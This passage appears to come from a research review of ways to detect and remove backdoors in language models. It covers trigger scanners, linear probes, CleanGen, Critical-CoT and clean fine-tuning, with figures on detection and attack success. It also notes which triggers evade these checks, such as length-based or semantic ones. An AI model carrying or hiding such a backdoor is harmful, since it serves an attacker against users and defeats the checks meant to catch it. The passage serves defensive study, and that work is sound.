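The scanner then groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of that group, joins the ones that overlap, and cuts the result into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. This avoids searching every possible sequence of tokens.

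To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects on the model. One is a change in attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend strongly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt attend to them very little. For a candidate of $X$ tokens in an input of $N$ tokens, the scanner computes the average attention from the prompt to the candidate,

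$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij},$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over parts of the network. A low value suggests that the model is processing the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

Another effect is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. An open question has many plausible continuations, but a trigger with a fixed target output leaves almost no choice. With $p_t$ as the model's probabilities at step $t$ of its response, the average over $S$ steps is

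$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w).$$

The full version adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these also lower entropy.

The remaining measure compares the response with what the model would have written otherwise. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens it wrote without the candidate, and $|V|$ is the size of its vocabulary, then

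$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal response improbable. The scanner adds the three quantities with fixed weights, averages over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

The scanner runs a final test to decide whether to raise an alarm. For fixed outputs, it adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It raises an alarm if a candidate changes the similarity of the responses, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For code, it raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which an analysis tool finds security flaws.

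The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, Gemma-3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

#### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. They tested the scanner on 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and six trained to write vulnerable code. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and all but two had backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six code backdoors.

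They also compared the scanner with two earlier methods on four groups of fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt and requires the defender to know the target output.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | *Trigger in the Haystack* | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
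| Gemma-3, 270M | 6 | 83.3% | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

The lead over ICLScan is large, but the lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's figures correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, although the table lists six or 12 models in each group. One model could account for most of the gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama.

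In three of the five missed fixed-output models, the highest-ranked candidate was a fragment of the target sentence, which also strongly affects what the model writes next. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The 88% detection rate is for a single backdoor, since all 41 models had the same trigger and target output. The models also had ample opportunity to memorise the poisoned examples, which made up half of the roughly 2,600 used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker plants the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the scanner could extract a few hundred poisoned documents from a model pretrained on billions of tokens.

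The defender also has to assume something about the target output. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in the ranking formula and different final tests for the two backdoors. Anyone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run both versions and add further tests for other target outputs, such as a slanted opinion.

One of the five successes on code is doubtful because the candidate that led to the detection was a fragment of ordinary program code that did not resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an approximate trigger, but it might lead any model to write a kind of program in which security flaws are common. Running the code test on clean models would have helped settle this, but the researchers report false positives only for the fixed-output test.

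That test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It came close to raising one on a version of Llama 2, whose answers became unusually similar after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases and left triggers that vary or depend on context for later work. A length trigger would presumably escape this search, since it has no string to recover. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the target output is fixed and may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where a developer hides a response in a model so the model can be identified later. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

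### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoored models are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 on a public repository has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 without. The probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

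$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.083,$$

so only about 8% of the alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Thirteen clean models are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate below 0.09%. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%, Bullwinkel and colleagues would need to scan about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

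A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Independent mistakes are unlikely when both scanners look for the same signs. A scanner that recovers a candidate trigger is more useful in practice, because a person can try the trigger on new prompts and read the responses. If the model answers every question with the same hostile sentence, it very likely has a backdoor.

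With the same figures, a negative scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

### Searching for a known kind of backdoor

A backdoor is easier to find when the defender knows that it exists and what it does. In 2024, Rando, Croce and colleagues reported on a competition to find universal jailbreak backdoors, like the one that Rando and Tramèr planted through preference data. Contestants in such a search can test each candidate trigger on harmful requests, since the right one should make the model comply. Someone checking a downloaded model doesn't know which output to look for, or whether there is a backdoor at all. Truong and Le cite the competition as an example of work that assumes partial knowledge of the trigger.

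Raghuram and colleagues object to some other competitions because contestants could tune their methods on models labelled as clean or poisoned, and the attacks on those models were often similar to those in the final test. A defender would rarely have such examples, so methods tuned this way may do worse in practice than in the contest.

### Probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested whether probes could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to show their backdoored behaviour. Anthropic trained the probes on generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs included no examples of the trigger or the target output.

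The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of the backdoored behaviour would get a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The number of false alarms would still depend on where the defender sets the threshold. Triggered prompts are also likely to be a tiny share of all prompts, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms could be false.

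Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem for testing a model before release, because a probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It matters much less for monitoring a model in use, when an attacker enters the trigger deliberately or a user enters it by accident.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) raises another objection, suggesting that simple probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple an example of deception. Training a model to do one conspicuous thing on cue may change its activations far more than deception that arises in other ways. The paper tests probes on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

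This objection, like the similar one to *Sleeper Agents*, is weaker against claims about backdoors, though a probe's success may still depend on the target output. A question about danger is a natural way to find activations related to writing vulnerable code, but it may work poorly for those related to recommending a particular brand, because the model might not represent such a recommendation as dangerous.

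### While the model runs

CleanGen checks each token as the model writes it, by comparing the model with a second, reference model. The defender needs a reference that doesn't share the backdoor, and access to both models' token probabilities. For a token $w$, the suspicion score is

$$s = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(w)}.$$

If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01, the score is 90. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 20 in their benchmark, so CleanGen would replace that word with one from the reference model.

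CleanGen was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat with five kinds of trigger for each target output. The average attack success rate fell from 84.09% to 0.09% when the target was a refusal, but only from 84.24% to 42.22% when the target was compliance with harmful requests. The 84.24% comes from the paper's main results. Its table of defences gives 96.14% instead, but that column repeats the results for sentiment labels. Some of the remaining compliance was not due to the backdoor, since the unpoisoned model complied with 26.32% of harmful requests when a trigger was present.

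Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two targets to how much their outputs vary. The backdoored refusals are nearly the same each time, so there is a consistent pattern to suppress, while harmful answers differ with each request.

The need for a reference model limits CleanGen's usefulness. Raghuram and colleagues observe of defences in general that anyone with a model known to be clean may not need a defence, because they can use that model instead. CleanGen therefore makes most sense when the clean model is less capable than the suspect one. But then each replacement token comes from the weaker model, and the defender has to run both models.

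Li and colleagues also tried changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At a temperature of 3.0, the ASR for refusals fell to 18.05%. That setting is extreme, because a token 1,000 times as probable as another at the normal temperature of 1 is only 10 times as probable at 3. Ordinary answers would probably get much worse, yet the reported perplexity stayed at 7.66, the same as without a defence. The perplexity test probably scored fixed text using the model's unchanged weights. If so, it can't measure how much the higher temperature or CleanGen's replacements degrade the model's answers.

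The temperature was chosen by searching for the best result, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger. Asking GPT-4 to spot prompts containing a trigger also worked poorly when the backdoor's target response was a refusal.

#### Checking the reasoning

Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to look for contradictions between its chain of thought and its final answer, so it requires only the ability to add instructions to a prompt. This suits attacks that change the answer and leave the reasoning intact. BadChain adds a reasoning step that leads to the wrong answer, so the reasoning and the answer don't contradict each other.

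Truong and Le therefore trained models to recognise the attack itself. Their method, Critical-CoT, requires access to the weights but no knowledge of the particular trigger or target output. They built poisoned prompts in the style of BadChain, along with questions that had a trigger but no demonstrations. They instructed a clean model to look for tampering, and it wrote responses that pointed out the trigger or the added step and then solved the problem normally. They then fine-tuned the model they wanted to protect on these responses, leaving out the instructions so that it would learn to check unprompted.

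That stage alone caused too many false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. A second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to give warnings on poisoned prompts and normal answers on clean ones. It reduced false alarms to 1.0% and raised accuracy to 91.7%. About 1,000 training examples, half of them clean, were enough.

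The table compares defences for GPT-OSS-20B. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses that include the attacker's added step, and accuracy is measured on questions without the trigger.

| Defence | GSM8K: ASR | GSM8K: accuracy | CSQA: ASR | CSQA: accuracy | MATH: ASR | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 93.9% | 90.4% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.1% | 96.5% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
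| ONION | 64.8% | 87.9% | 64.6% | 86.5% | 63.8% | 82.3% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 63.8% | 88.2% | 64.2% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 86.5% |
| Critical-CoT | 0.40% | 91.7% | 0.72% | 86.8% | 0.68% | 89.3% |

Critical-CoT almost eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by about one to two points. Shuffling the demonstrations, the defence tested with BadChain, lowered accuracy far more.

It is less clear how well Critical-CoT handles unfamiliar triggers. Truong and Le say that their two test triggers, a string of symbols and a rare phrase, were absent from the defensive training data. But their description of that data includes both triggers as examples. If the description is right, the test shows only that a model can recognise triggers it was trained on, which is much less useful.

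Their evidence on unfamiliar tasks is stronger. Models trained on arithmetic detected 92.6% to 96.6% of the added steps in multiple-choice questions, where the step takes a different form. Models trained on multiple-choice questions detected 89.9% to 95.6% of those in arithmetic problems.

Critical-CoT also worked on backdoors in the weights. Across three models, fine-tuning on poisoned reasoning gave average attack success rates of 83.84% to 98.94%, and the defence reduced them to below 1% on every dataset. It didn't restore the abilities the attack had damaged. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 74.4% of clean GSM8K questions correctly after the poisoning, and 72.8% after the defence. A developer would probably have noticed the damage from the poisoning without a backdoor detector.

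Truong and Le designed the method for triggers that look abnormal and did not test it on topics or other triggers based on meaning. A question about a politician, for example, contains no odd phrase for the model to identify.

### Removing a backdoor

A defender who has the model's weights can also try to train the backdoor out without finding it first. Raghuram and colleagues took their FLAN-T5 model, backdoored with poisoned short reviews of films, and fine-tuned it on clean reviews of restaurants and services. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on four kinds of review.

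| Reviews used for testing | Never poisoned | Backdoored | After 20,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 9.87% | 99.23% | 86.40% | 52.85% |
| Long film reviews | 6.67% | 72.94% | 13.16% | 9.33% |
| Restaurants and services | 2.97% | 84.97% | 11.05% | 4.96% |
| Products | 3.70% | 77.47% | 12.78% | 7.63% |

The training nearly removed the backdoor from every kind of review except the kind the attacker had poisoned. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in short film reviews, and that the clean data rarely contained those words. Accuracy fell by at most about two points on short film reviews and rose on the others.

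These are large amounts of clean data for a small model. The poisoned training set had 6,920 reviews, and even the smaller clean set was almost three times that size. Less may be enough if the clean data is of the same kind as the poisoned data, but the defender first has to know which kind the attacker poisoned.

Li and colleagues used far less data, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 clean examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They also tested three other ways of changing the weights. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision, here using four bits. Pruning, as used here, sets the less important half of the weights to zero. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean data while encouraging its activations to stay consistent from layer to layer under small disturbances. The ASRs in the table are averages over five kinds of trigger, and the perplexities are for the models with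 refusal backdoors.

| Method | Refusal: ASR | Harmful compliance: ASR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% | 7.66 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% | 7.66 |
| Quantisation | 81.50% | 83.03% | 7.56 |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% | 11.93 |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% | 7.66 |

None of the four methods meaningfully affected harmful compliance. The misprinted baseline of 96.14% would make each appear to have lowered the rate by at least 10 points. The corrected baseline also fits the paper's comment that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes increased the attack success rate. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would make this particular backdoor more effective.

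The content of the clean data probably also matters. General instructions give the model little practice in refusing harmful requests. Safety comparisons give it more, and Sanderson and colleagues nearly eliminated this kind of backdoor by training on them. But safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, so defenders can't rely on it.

Clean fine-tuning weakened some refusal backdoors much more than others. It cut the attack success rate from 98.99% to 11.20% when the trigger was a phrase naming a company, but only from 94.50% to 70.11% when the trigger was a single invented word. The clean examples may have contained some of the ordinary words in the phrase but almost certainly didn't contain the invented word, so training would have had less chance to weaken the model's response to it.

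All of these removal results come from researchers who knew the trigger and could measure the ASR before and after the repair. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can apply CROW but can't tell whether the resulting ASR is closer to 4.66% or 85.62%. The defender can scan the repaired model, but if the scanner finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone, or the scanner may have been unable to detect it even before the repair.
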